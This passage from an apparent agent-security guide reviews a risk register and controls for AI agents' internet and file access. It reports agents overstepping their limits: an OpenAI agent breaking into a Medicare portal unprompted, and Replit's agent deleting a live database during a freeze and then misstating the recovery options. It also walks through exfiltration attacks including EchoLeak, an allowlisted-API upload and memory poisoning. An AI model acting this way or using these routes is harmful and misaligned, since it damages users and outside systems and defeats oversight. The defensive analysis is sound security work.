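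Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns for agents that resist prompt injection. Khoo and colleagues mention this work but consider research of this kind too narrow or too general for organisations to put into practice. The closest control in their register is a Level 2 recommendation to use a dedicated model to extract the required fields from an input and discard the rest. For an agent that needs only a few facts from each page, such as prices or dates, this control is simple to add and could reasonably be at Level 1.

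### Where ARC covers outgoing traffic

ARC's two internet risks, prompt injection and unreliable websites, both concern incoming content. The register deals with outgoing traffic only under other capabilities:

- **Code Execution:** run the agent's code in an isolated environment with network access blocked by default (Level 0).
- **Computer Use:** limit the agent to safe and trusted resources (Level 1).
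- **System Management:** limit the number of simultaneous queries to external systems (Level 0).
- **Official Communication and Business Transactions:** require approval for sensitive messages (Level 0) and for payments or bookings (Level 1).

Where the agent needs a connection, LatticeFlow advises organisations to enforce the first two with allowlists. The limit on simultaneous queries restricts the amount of traffic the agent sends but not its destination.

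Vibe Coder runs code, so the network block would apply to the programs it writes if the team found the associated risk relevant. Researcher has none of these capabilities, so a team could adopt every control in Researcher's set and still let it contact any address on the internet.

The register's two internet risks don't cover what the agent sends out, though much of the damage from injection happens through outgoing requests. Khoo and colleagues themselves warn that the harm from web injection can extend "beyond the system's boundaries". An organisation could add a third risk, that the agent sends private data or harmful requests to outside systems. A suitable Level 0 control would be to block all destinations except those the task needs.

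### How to limit outgoing access

Developers can combine several limits, since each leaves something open:

| Limit | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No network** | The agent's programs cannot connect to anything | Software installed beforehand may be malicious |
| **Domain allowlist** | The agent can connect only to listed sites | A listed site may accept uploads or have security flaws |
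| **Read-only requests** | The agent can fetch pages but not submit data | A web address can itself carry data |
| **Cached search** | The agent reads copies stored by a search provider | The copies may be false, hostile or out of date |
| **Separate credentials** | The agent has its own account with few rights | An attacker can misuse the rights it does have |

Codex has no internet access by default while the agent is working, according to OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese version of its guide to agent internet access. Setup scripts can still go online to install the packages a project needs before the agent starts work. This order is sensible because a hostile page that the agent reads later can't influence those downloads. The packages may still be harmful, so the team has to choose them carefully.

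A team that needs more can turn on internet access for one environment at a time. It can start with an empty allowlist and add domains, or use OpenAI's preset list for common software packages. It can also restrict HTTP methods, the types of request a program may send to a website, such as GET, which retrieves a page, and POST, which submits data. Allowing GET but not POST would have stopped the command in the GitHub example.

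When Codex runs on a developer's own computer, its default sandbox also keeps the network off. OpenAI has separate settings for turning the network on and for restricting where commands can connect. A developer who only turns the network on could give the agent much wider access than intended. An organisation that manages these settings centrally should therefore set both together.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses an allowlist to control internet access. Commands inside its sandbox can't connect to the internet directly. According to Anthropic, they can only reach a proxy, a program that passes on requests and refuses connections to domains that are not on the list. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so a command that the agent has been tricked into running can't simply rewrite the rules. The operating system enforces the sandbox's boundary, so it also applies to every program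 a command starts.

Anthropic presents the sandbox partly as a remedy for approval fatigue, since the agent can work freely inside it without asking about every command. When a command tries to reach a new domain, the user still has to refuse it, allow it once or add it permanently to the list of allowed domains. A hurried user may choose the permanent option to avoid being asked again, and the list will slowly grow, so someone should prune it from time to time.

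In both products, these network rules apply to the commands the agent runs, but a search tool on the provider's servers or a remote MCP server may reach the internet another way. Before relying on an allowlist, a team should ask the agent to contact a forbidden site through each of its tools and confirm that every attempt fails.

Cached search suits agents that only need to read web pages. The provider fetches and stores pages in advance and gives the agent the stored copy. The agent's request never reaches the website, so an attacker who owns the site can't collect data from the addresses the agent opens. The provider still sees the search terms, and the stored page may still contain planted instructions.

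Separate credentials matter most when an agent uses a browser. If it works in the user's own browser, it may already be logged in to email, bank and internal company sites, and instructions on a hostile page could direct it to any of them. An agent with a fresh browser profile and its own limited account has far less to misuse. ARC also has a Level 0 control for Computer Use under which the agent pauses while a person enters sensitive data. This keeps the password from the agent, but the agent can still act in the account once the person has logged in.

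Logs help a team notice when one of these limits has stopped an attack. Codex can export a log of the connections its proxy allowed and denied, along with user prompts and tool approvals. OpenAI notes that traditional security logs show that a program attempted a connection, but not why. If Codex's log shows that it read a web page and then repeatedly tried to reach an unfamiliar server, a security team has good reason to look at that page.

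### Why an allowed site can still leak data

Claude Code's network filter restricts which domains a program can reach, but Anthropic warns that it does not otherwise inspect the traffic. This is a risk because many useful sites let anyone upload material. For example, a developer may allow GitHub so that the agent can download code. Instructions on a hostile page could then lead the agent to post private code in a public GitHub project that an attacker controls, and the filter would allow the upload because GitHub is an approved domain.

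The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such a leak in October 2025, using the feature that lets Claude run code. The default allowlist included the address of Anthropic's service for programmers, which accepts file uploads. Rehberger planted instructions that contained the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's data to that account.

Withholding the user's credentials would not have prevented this, because the attacker supplied the key. Combining the allowlist with read-only requests is more effective. The allowlist keeps the agent away from the attacker's own server, where even the web address it requests can leak data, and the read-only rule blocks most uploads to shared sites. Some uploads could still get through, because some sites accept changes through ordinary page requests.

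Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can usually see which domain a program contacts but not which page it requests or what it sends. To enforce read-only access, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which gives it access to everything that passes through, including passwords. Anthropic lets organisations substitute their own proxy with any rules they like for outgoing traffic. For software packages, an organisation can avoid the need to decrypt traffic by keeping an internal copy of the packages it has approved and letting the agent download only from there.

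### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare website.

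In its later email to the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to run commands on the server by submitting them through the portal's public interface. The model needed no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, likewise reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data.

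Neither account mentions an attacker or a planted instruction. If there was neither, the agent attacked a website on its own initiative while doing an ordinary research task, and guardrails and escape filtering would have had nothing to detect. Neither of ARC's internet risks describes such a case. The closest entry in the register is a plan that overlooks safety implications, and the controls for that entry do not restrict where the agent can connect.

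A domain allowlist might not have helped either, because someone setting up an agent to study medical spending in Australia could reasonably have included the Medicare statistics site. Limiting the agent to read-only requests might not have protected the server, because anyone who can request a page can exploit some server flaws. Cached search would have been much safer, because the agent could have read stored copies of the published statistics without sending anything to the government's server. However, it could not have run new queries on the portal, so its research might have been less complete.

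Live monitoring might also have limited the damage, because an alert after the failed attempts at the health institute could have stopped the agent before it reached the second site. Instead, OpenAI's security team documented the breach almost two months later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event.

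In October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the decision followed a series of incidents. Cutting the connection is practical in training, where a developer can replace websites with stored copies or simulations. Organisations that use agents for current research need fresh information, but many of their agents could get it through a search provider without contacting the websites themselves.

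## What controls does access to files and databases call for?

An agent with write access to files or databases can destroy an organisation's records by misreading a request or running a command in the wrong folder, even without an attacker or an internet connection. Staff can often repair this damage if they have a copy of the data, so the controls for file access include ways to recover from harm as well as prevent it.

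### ARC's controls for the four file risks

ARC's register lists four risks under File & Data Management. The pairing errors in the printed version are worse here than for internet access, because up to two controls for each risk appear under the risk before it. The wording of the controls makes most of the intended pairings clear. Levels are in brackets:

| Risk | Controls as printed | Controls after correction |
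|---|---|---|
| **Unintended overwriting or deletion** | Versioning or soft delete (0); rate limits on database operations (0); check queries for efficiency (2) | No write access unless strictly necessary (1); human approval for destructive changes (1); versioning or soft delete (0) |
| **Database overload** | Caching (0); detect personal data in what the agent reads (1); no access to sensitive data unless strictly required (2) | Rate limits on database operations (0); check queries for efficiency (2); caching (0) |
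| **Exposure of sensitive data** | Scan outside files (0); limit changes to system resources (0) | Detect personal data in what the agent reads (1); no access to sensitive data unless strictly required (2) |
| **Prompt injection through files** | Prefer reliable web domains (1); log system health (0) | Scan outside files (0); probably also guardrails on incoming text (0) |

For access to files and databases, Khoo and colleagues list a preference for reliable domains, which has nothing to do with files. They may have meant the control numbered just before it, the guardrail against prompt injection, but this is a guess.

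Suppose a team has an agent that edits documents but runs no code. If the team follows the printed register, it will keep old versions of its files, but it won't find the advice to withhold write access or require approval for deletions. Both controls are listed under vulnerable code, a risk this agent doesn't have. The printed controls for exposure don't keep any personal data away from the agent. LatticeFlow's copy has the same errors.

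Even after correction, the only Level 0 control for deletion is a means of recovering the data. As worded, it covers only "managed object stores", which are cloud services for storing files. LatticeFlow's longer description extends it to file stores and databases. A governance team should adopt the wider version, because under the narrower one a developer could comply without being able to recover data deleted from a laptop or a customer database.

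GovTech Singapore's *Capability Risks*, an earlier list, cites published cases for all four risks. It cites research on attacks that lead an application's language model to write harmful SQL database commands as a case of deletion. It cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the victim clicking anything, for both exposure and injection. The same incident can therefore involve both a planted document and a leaked record, so a team that scores the two risks separately should check that the scores make sense together.

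### Limiting what the agent can change

The simplest protection against deletion is to give the agent read-only access. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, suggests asking whether a failure would affect one file or the whole organisation.

Microsoft's *Control agent capabilities using least privilege* gives the example of a coding agent that can read a project's contents but write only to pull requests, which are proposed changes. The agent can comment on a proposal but can't alter the project's files itself.

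An agent that writes code or reports needs somewhere to save them. Developers can give it one project folder to write in and make everything else read-only or invisible. In a sandbox, they can make a folder read-only by attaching it as a read-only mount. The operating system then blocks every attempt to change the folder, including attempts by any program the agent starts, such as a script it has just written.

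A check inside the agent's own file-editing tool is weaker. If the tool only checks that a file's path begins with the project folder's name, a path containing ".." can still lead out of that folder. A link inside the folder may also point to a file elsewhere, and an agent with a terminal can skip the editing tool.

Command denylists have a similar weakness. ARC includes one as a Level 0 control for running code, and LatticeFlow suggests that it cover file deletion utilities. A few lines of Python can delete the same files without using those utilities. The list may still catch careless commands, but file permissions should be the main protection.

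Some files inside the project folder need extra protection:

- **Keys and passwords.** Developers often keep these in ordinary text files next to the code. The sandbox should block the agent from reading them. If the agent has to run the program it is working on, it can use a password that opens only a test database.
- **The agent's own settings.** These may include the list of commands it can run without asking. An agent that can edit the list can give itself more permissions.
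- **Files that other programs run automatically.** A Git hook, for example, is a script that runs when a developer saves a change to the code's history. An agent confined to a sandbox could write a harmful hook, and the developer would later run it outside the sandbox with full permissions.

Databases have their own permissions, which administrators group into roles. A role for the fact-checking system would allow it to read the knowledge base and nothing else. Blocking deletion is not enough for an agent that has to update records, because it could still overwrite every customer's address with a blank. A safer design lets the agent add new entries but not change old ones, and has ordinary software treat the latest entry as current. This takes more storage, and developers may have to redesign the database.

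### The Replit deletion

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test of Replit's coding agent by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin in July 2025. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

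Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. But the agent had permission to change the live database, so the freeze depended on the language model obeying that instruction. In ARC's terms, the two Level 1 controls for deletion existed only as text in a conversation. A database role without write access would have enforced the freeze.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, would not work. He later recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. But the same passage describes the feature's effect on the "development environment", so a user might reasonably have doubted whether it covered live data.

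A user in this position should get recovery advice from the documentation or the provider's staff. The agent's answer was wrong, and a user who believed it might have given up or, worse, kept working in the damaged database and made recovery harder.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database and that this "should never be possible". According to Nolan, Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and improving its rollback system. It also began work on a mode that lets the agent discuss plans without changing the code.

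Separating the test and live databases is probably the most useful of these changes, because an agent can then make mistakes in the test copy without affecting customers. This works only if the credentials are separate too, since an agent that can read a file containing the live database's password could still change the live data.

None of the 88 controls in ARC's register requires separate test and production databases. A team could infer this requirement from the advice to withhold unnecessary write access, but it should have its own entry, at Level 0 for any agent that writes or runs code. The test database should contain invented records, because a copy of real customer data would prevent the deletion problem but add another place where that data could leak.

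### The deleted drive

In the other deletion case that GovTech Singapore reports, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a developer's D: drive while "clearing cache". A cache holds temporary files that a program can recreate, so deleting one is normally harmless. GovTech treats the case as a misunderstanding that turned an ambiguous request into a catastrophic command.

The agent must have been able to delete files across the drive, not just in the cache. The missing control was a limit on where it could write. If the operating system had confined the agent to the project folder, the same command would have failed or, at worst, emptied that folder.

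Human approval would have been less reliable here. A developer who had asked the agent to clear a cache would expect a deletion command and could easily miss that its path was wrong.

GovTech doesn't mention whether the developer recovered anything. A personal drive is generally harder to restore than a hosted database, because files deleted from the command line usually bypass the recycle bin and many people have no recent backup of their second drive.

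Agents that anyone can install create a wider problem because people can run them on their personal computers. IMDA warns that the assistant OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls, so users must add their own guardrails. In its main framework, IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a primary work or personal device that holds sensitive data, or giving it unrestricted access to files. Running the agent on a separate machine or virtual machine that holds only copies of the files it needs would limit a mistake to those copies.

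### Keeping copies that the agent cannot delete

Organisations can keep copies in several ways. Versioning saves the earlier copy whenever a program overwrites a file. Soft delete hides a deleted item for a set period before removing it permanently. A snapshot records the state of a whole disk or database at one moment.

The interval between backups determines how much work a deletion can destroy. With a snapshot every midnight, a deletion at 5 p.m. could erase 17 hours of changes. Many databases can also log every change, which lets staff restore the state from just before the mistake.

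Backups help less with errors that nobody notices. Suppose an agent has been entering wrong addresses for 45 days and the organisation keeps snapshots for 30. Every remaining snapshot contains some of the errors. Even if a clean snapshot existed, restoring it would erase 45 days of correct changes, so staff would have to find and repair the bad entries one at a time. A log of the agent's changes would make this much easier.

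Backups protect against an agent only if the agent cannot delete them. If one account can delete both the database and its backups, one mistaken command or clean-up script can remove everything. An attacker who gains control of the agent also has good reason to destroy the backups first. A synchronised folder has a similar flaw, because deleting a file in one copy deletes it in the other.

Backups need a separate account whose credentials the agent never sees, so the agent can't delete them. Some storage services can also block all deletions until a fixed date. The agent must not be able to change that date or shorten how long the system keeps old versions, since either would let it delete them indirectly. ARC's versioning control doesn't specify who may delete the versions, so a governance team should add this. Before deployment, the team can test the arrangement by trying to delete a backup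 from the agent's account, then restoring one.

Restoring the data doesn't always reverse the consequences of a change. IMDA notes that a change is hard to undo once it triggers obligations such as a contract or a sale. If an agent wrongly marks 500 orders as paid, staff can correct the database in minutes, but they can't easily recover orders the warehouse has already delivered. An organisation could delay such consequences, for example by having the warehouse wait an hour before acting on a bulk change.

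### Overload from bad queries

An agent can make a database unusable without changing any data. If it searches a large table by a column with no index, the database may have to read every row. An agent that gets no answer may also repeat the query, which slows the database further.

ARC's Level 0 controls are rate limits and caching, which means storing the answers to common queries. A limit on the number of queries stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but a single bad query may be enough to overload the database. For example, comparing every row of a million-row table with every row of another the same size involves a trillion pairs. A time limit would stop this query, and LatticeFlow mentions timeouts as one way to implement the control.

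Caching is an odd choice for Level 0, where developers can't adapt the controls. It reduces repeated work but can return an out-of-date answer, which is unacceptable for a bank balance or a stock level, so developers of such systems would need to adapt it. Checking queries before they run, which ARC puts at Level 2, would help with more kinds of overload. Developers could also direct the agent to a separate copy of the database, so that a slow query doesn't hold up customers.

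### Keeping sensitive data out of reach

ARC has two controls for exposure, withholding data and detecting personal data, and it makes detection more binding even though detection is the weaker control. A detector can find phone and identity numbers because they have a recognisable form, but it is less likely to recognise an unannounced merger or a trade secret. Detection also has to trigger a response, and LatticeFlow suggests measures such as stricter filtering of the agent's output or extra authorisation.

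Withholding the data is more effective because an agent can't leak what it never received. For an agent that analyses orders, a database administrator can create a view of the database without names and addresses. IMDA describes a stricter version at Terminal 3, whose payroll agent never receives salaries, identity numbers or bank details. These stay in secure hardware, which performs the calculations and gives the agent only reference codes and general reasons for any problems.

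Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, limits the data available to an agent that answers questions from the public. Its internal agents can access as much company information as possible, but the public agent has its own memory, built from a dataset that the internal agents select. According to IMDA, staff also vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. The separation is sensible, although the internal agents could select something confidential by mistake. A person should check the dataset, which is easier than checking every answer.

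IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This prevents a junior employee from reading the payroll through an agent. But if a director's agent stores salaries in a memory that it shares with other users' sessions, the junior employee may still receive them in an answer. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this.

Exposed passwords and keys are dangerous because they open other systems, but the organisation can cancel them, unlike an exposed medical record or home address. This is a good reason to move the control that withholds sensitive personal data up to Level 0 for agents that can do their job without the data.

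### Instructions hidden in files

A document can contain planted instructions just as a web page can, and guardrails have the same limits with both. ARC's main control is to scan unknown or outside files before the agent opens them. LatticeFlow mentions antivirus software, malware scanners and tools that look for prompt injection. Antivirus software looks for harmful programs, so it would usually miss a plain English sentence in a contract that tells the agent to change the payment details.

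It can also be hard to tell which files are "unknown or external" once they have been moved. If an employee saves a supplier's emailed invoice in a shared folder, for example, an agent may later treat it as an internal document. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can travel through a system. A simple application would be to label each outside file when it arrives and keep the label on any copies or agent-written summaries. The agent could then read labelled files but would need approval before making any change based on them.

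### When to ask a person

Human approval is most useful for changes that nobody can undo. IMDA recommends it for permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments, and for unusual behaviour such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. If staff can easily reverse an action, they can check it afterwards. Dayos does this with the helpdesk requests that its agent handles alone. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks, and staff can correct any errors because every action the agent takes on these requests is reversible.

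Organisations need to define destructive changes carefully. GovTech Singapore's sample rule requires a manager's approval for changes that affect more than 100 records. Some databases report that deleting an entire table affected zero rows, so software that relies on this count would let the deletion through. Deleting one record can also be serious if it holds the settings for a whole service. A better rule would keep the numerical limit and also require approval for deleting any table or changing certain critical records.

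The software that carries out the action has to enforce the approval requirement. If the database accepts a deletion only with a code that the approver's system issues, the agent can't ignore the requirement as Replit's agent did.

In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command, even though a shell command can delete far more than one edit can. IMDA reports that CodeBuddy asks for approval again if a later command looks suspicious, for example if a command the user approved for fetching documentation now also writes an unexpected file. This protection works only if the software detects the change, so an approval that covers only one use would be safer for deletion commands.

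People also need to understand what they are approving. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. In one of IMDA's examples, the explanation correctly states that a command creates a full backup of a database and leaves the original unchanged. It doesn't mention that the backup may include personal records and would need the same protection as the original.

If the model that wrote a command also writes its explanation, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. An agent that mistook a drive for a cache could describe a command that erases the drive as clearing the cache. The approval screen should therefore also show facts that ordinary software has checked, such as the full path, the number of files and whether a backup exists.

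### Why people stop reading the requests

Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 2,000 would destroy something important. A person who reviews every request would see a dangerous one about once every 40 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

A sandbox can reduce the number of requests. If only two a day remain and the dangerous one still reaches the reviewer, it is one request in 80, and the same person is much more likely to notice it. This works only if the sandbox confines the routine work, since nobody reviews that work in advance.

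IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often people reject or modify an agent's actions (the human override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving requests without reading them. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from other reviewers' decisions.

In the example with 50 requests a day, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.05% of them, so the rejection rate can hardly distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything. Response times are more informative, because nobody can check a long command and its file paths in one second. But reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before clicking.

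A more direct test is to insert a few harmless fake requests that a careful reviewer should reject, such as one to delete a dummy customer database. If a reviewer approves eight out of ten, approval is providing little protection. The organisation should then send reviewers fewer requests or restrict the agent's permissions, because telling people to pay more attention is unlikely to work for long.

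IMDA suggests requiring a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects a high-risk action. This slows people down, so it suits a few deletions a week better than 50 edits a day. Reviewers also need relevant expertise. If Vibe Coder's users had to approve a database command, a technical colleague would have to review it for them, or the software would have to forbid the command.

The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if the approver is unreachable or if no approval policy covers it. An agent working overnight may then have to wait until morning, but for a permanent deletion the delay is usually worth it.

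### File controls and internet controls compared

An organisation can often undo file damage if it has copies, but it can't take back leaked data. It can therefore accept some risk that an agent will delete files, as long as it regularly tests its backups. Nearly all the protection for sensitive data has to be in place before the agent gets access.

| Access | Danger | Prevention | Recovery | Remaining weakness |
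|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Files** | Deletion or overwriting | Read-only roles, one writable folder, approval for destructive changes | Old versions, snapshots and backups under a separate account | Recent work is lost, and unnoticed errors may outlast the copies |
| **Files** | Database overload | Rate limits, time limits, a separate copy for queries | Stop the query and restart the service | Customers may lose service in the meantime |
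| **Files** | Exposure of sensitive data | Restricted views, blocked paths, separate memories | Cancel exposed passwords and keys | Nobody can recall personal data, and some agents need it |
| **Files** | Instructions hidden in files | Scanning, guardrails, labels for outside files | Remove the file and restore what the agent changed | Plain English can pass a scanner |
| **Internet** | Instructions hidden in web pages | Structured search, guardrails | Reverse the agent's actions where possible | Attackers adapt to the defences |
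| **Internet** | False information | Reliable domains, independent sources | Correct the report and tell its readers | Readers may already have acted on it |
| **Internet** | Private data sent out | No network, or an allowlist with read-only requests | Cancel exposed passwords and keys | Allowed sites may accept uploads |
| **Internet** | Harm to outside systems | Cached search, limited accounts, live monitoring | Depends on the other organisation's backups | The agent's owner may find out late |

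## What changes when one agent holds several capabilities at once?

Some harms need two or more capabilities together, but ARC's register lists risks one capability at a time. Khoo and colleagues mention "combinatorial risks", which arise when capabilities interact, and leave them to the assessment of residual risk, after the team has chosen its controls.

Suppose a company runs two agents. One answers employees' questions about confidential contracts and has no internet connection. An instruction planted in a contract could distort its answers but couldn't make it send the contract to an outsider. The other agent searches the web for market news and has no company data, so it has no secrets to leak even if it reads a hostile page. Then the company gives the contract agent the search tool. An attacker can now plant instructions in a web page telling the agent to look up the lowest price the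 company would accept, then open a link to the attacker's site with that price written into the address.

The team might have scored exposure of the contracts 4 for impact and 1 for likelihood, because only employees saw the answers. It might have scored web injection 2 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Neither risk reaches GovTech's moderate threshold of 3 on both scales. In the merged agent, theft of a contract through a web page combines the first risk's impact of 4 with the second's likelihood of 5. ARC asks teams to score each system in its own setting, so a careful team would catch this, but one that reused its old scores would require no controls for either risk.

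ARC's 13 capabilities form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. That is too many to assess one by one, so a shorter list of dangerous combinations is more practical.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent can send data out just by loading an image from another site or showing the user a link to click, because the address can contain the stolen data.

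A single ARC capability can meet more than one of these three conditions. Web access exposes an agent to untrusted content and also gives it a way to send data out. An email tool can meet all three, since strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox is private and the agent can send replies. GitHub's MCP server, one of Willison's examples, lets an agent read issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes. On an ARC form, all of this could fall under Other Programmatic Interfaces, a single capability with one listed risk, so even a short capability profile can contain the whole trifecta.

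*ASTELD* (2026) finds the trifecta in the assistant agent OpenClaw, where the part that reads outside content runs in the same security domain as the part that carries out actions with full system privileges. An attacker whose text reaches the model can therefore gain the user's access to the computer.

Willison argues in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the easiest to remove is usually the route by which data can leave. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, launched for ChatGPT in June 2026, which limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. ChatGPT can still read planted instructions in this mode, and they can make its answers wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode only for people at elevated risk because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

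### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found the trifecta in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
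3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which delivers the details to the attacker.

The attack got past a filter for prompt injection, a filter for outside links and an allowlist of domains. It bypassed the allowlist by using a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list and would fetch outside addresses on request.

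Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

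Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a leak, because Willison lists similar reports about commercial products, going back to one about ChatGPT in April 2023.

Data could leave Copilot through the window that displayed its answers. A developer filling in a capability form might have missed this route because Copilot could not send emails by itself. Capability forms should therefore cover every way the model's output can reach an outside computer, including links and images.

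ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, used an email with hidden instructions to make the agent search a Gmail inbox, add what it found to a web address, and visit that address. The request left from the provider's servers, so the victim's security logs might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only stolen data, but a hijacked agent could also delete records or make payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these harms too. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of the following in one session:

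- **Untrusted input:** it can process material that an attacker may have written.
- **Sensitive access:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **Power to act:** it can change state, such as a file or a booking, or communicate externally.

A new session begins when the agent starts with a fresh context window, so the model's input no longer contains the earlier material. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

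Meta borrowed the form of the rule from browser security. Chromium's *The Rule of Two* tells programmers never to combine all three of an unsafe programming language, untrustworthy input and the lack of a sandbox.

Meta applies its rule to three hypothetical agents:

| Agent | What it keeps | What its developers restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **Travel assistant** | Untrusted input from the web, and the user's private details | Power to act: a person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't visit addresses it has made up |
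| **Web research assistant** | Untrusted input, and the power to fill in forms and contact any site | Sensitive access: the browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| **Internal coding agent** | Access to some production systems, and the power to change them | Untrusted input: a filter admits data according to who wrote it |

The travel assistant still makes bookings, so "at most two" means the third property may remain under tight restrictions. Those restrictions can be hard to get right. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that came from the user, a search, or a page the tool had already opened. Willison recounts that in July 2026 Ayush Paul built a site where Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer by following links that spelled them out one letter at a time. Anthropic has since stopped allowing the tool to follow links from opened pages.

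Researcher resembles Meta's web research assistant. It complies with the rule unless someone gives it confidential information, such as an unannounced merger plan. Vibe Coder reads the web and changes files, so it complies only if its test environment contains no customer records or live passwords. If it deployed to the live service, a person would have to approve its actions, but its users can't judge code. Removing its web search would then be better, provided untrusted text can't reach it another way.

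A governance team could add the three properties to ARC's declaration form and create a register entry for agents that have all three. Developers would then score the combination before choosing controls, instead of discovering it at the end.

### What the rule leaves out

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent with untrusted input and the power to act can do damage even if it holds no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it could make changes only where they don't matter, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

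This answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems are sensitive. Ayzenberg counts a system as sensitive if it matters to the security of the agent's user, but other people's systems can matter too. Meta's web research assistant is allowed to contact any site, so if hijacked, it could attack a stranger's server without breaking the rule.

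The rule also defends only against prompt injection. Meta says it doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a live database without any reported attack. A team that removed all untrusted input from such an agent would satisfy the rule but still need backups and a restricted database role.

A more practical objection is that the rule makes agents less useful. An email assistant is useful because it reads messages from strangers, knows the user's affairs and sends replies. Under the rule, its owner must limit whose messages it reads, hide the inbox from it or approve what it sends. Meta acknowledges that some desirable agents will not fit the rule, such as background processes with no person available to approve actions.

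Approval may also provide less protection than the rule assumes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence. But in a later experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

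Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether a command can run. It would have blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts, covering only 72 scenarios, succeeded against three 2026 Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts any such check could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. Auto mode looks much better than a tired reviewer, but an agent that could empty a bank account also needs a fixed limit.

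### When does a session end?

The rule works only if nothing harmful passes from one session to the next. Suppose an agent reads the web on Monday and saves notes to its memory. On Tuesday, in a new session without web access, it loads the notes, opens the payroll and sends emails. Each session appears to have only two of the three properties, but Tuesday's notes may contain an instruction from a web page the agent read on Monday.

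The security researcher mbgsec's notes on the rule, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), ask whether changing state includes changing the agent's internal state, such as a scratch pad that it keeps between sessions. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads an instruction planted in its memory every time it starts. *ASTELD* reports that an attacker can alter OpenClaw's memory files so that the attack survives a restart.

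A session can sensibly be defined as lasting as long as anything the agent read in it remains available to it. Notes from a session with untrusted input would then count as untrusted input wherever the agent loads them. Developers could instead wipe the memory, or save only values that software can check, such as a date or a price. Wiping is the safest option, but it removes the main benefit of memory.

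### Why file limits and network limits need each other

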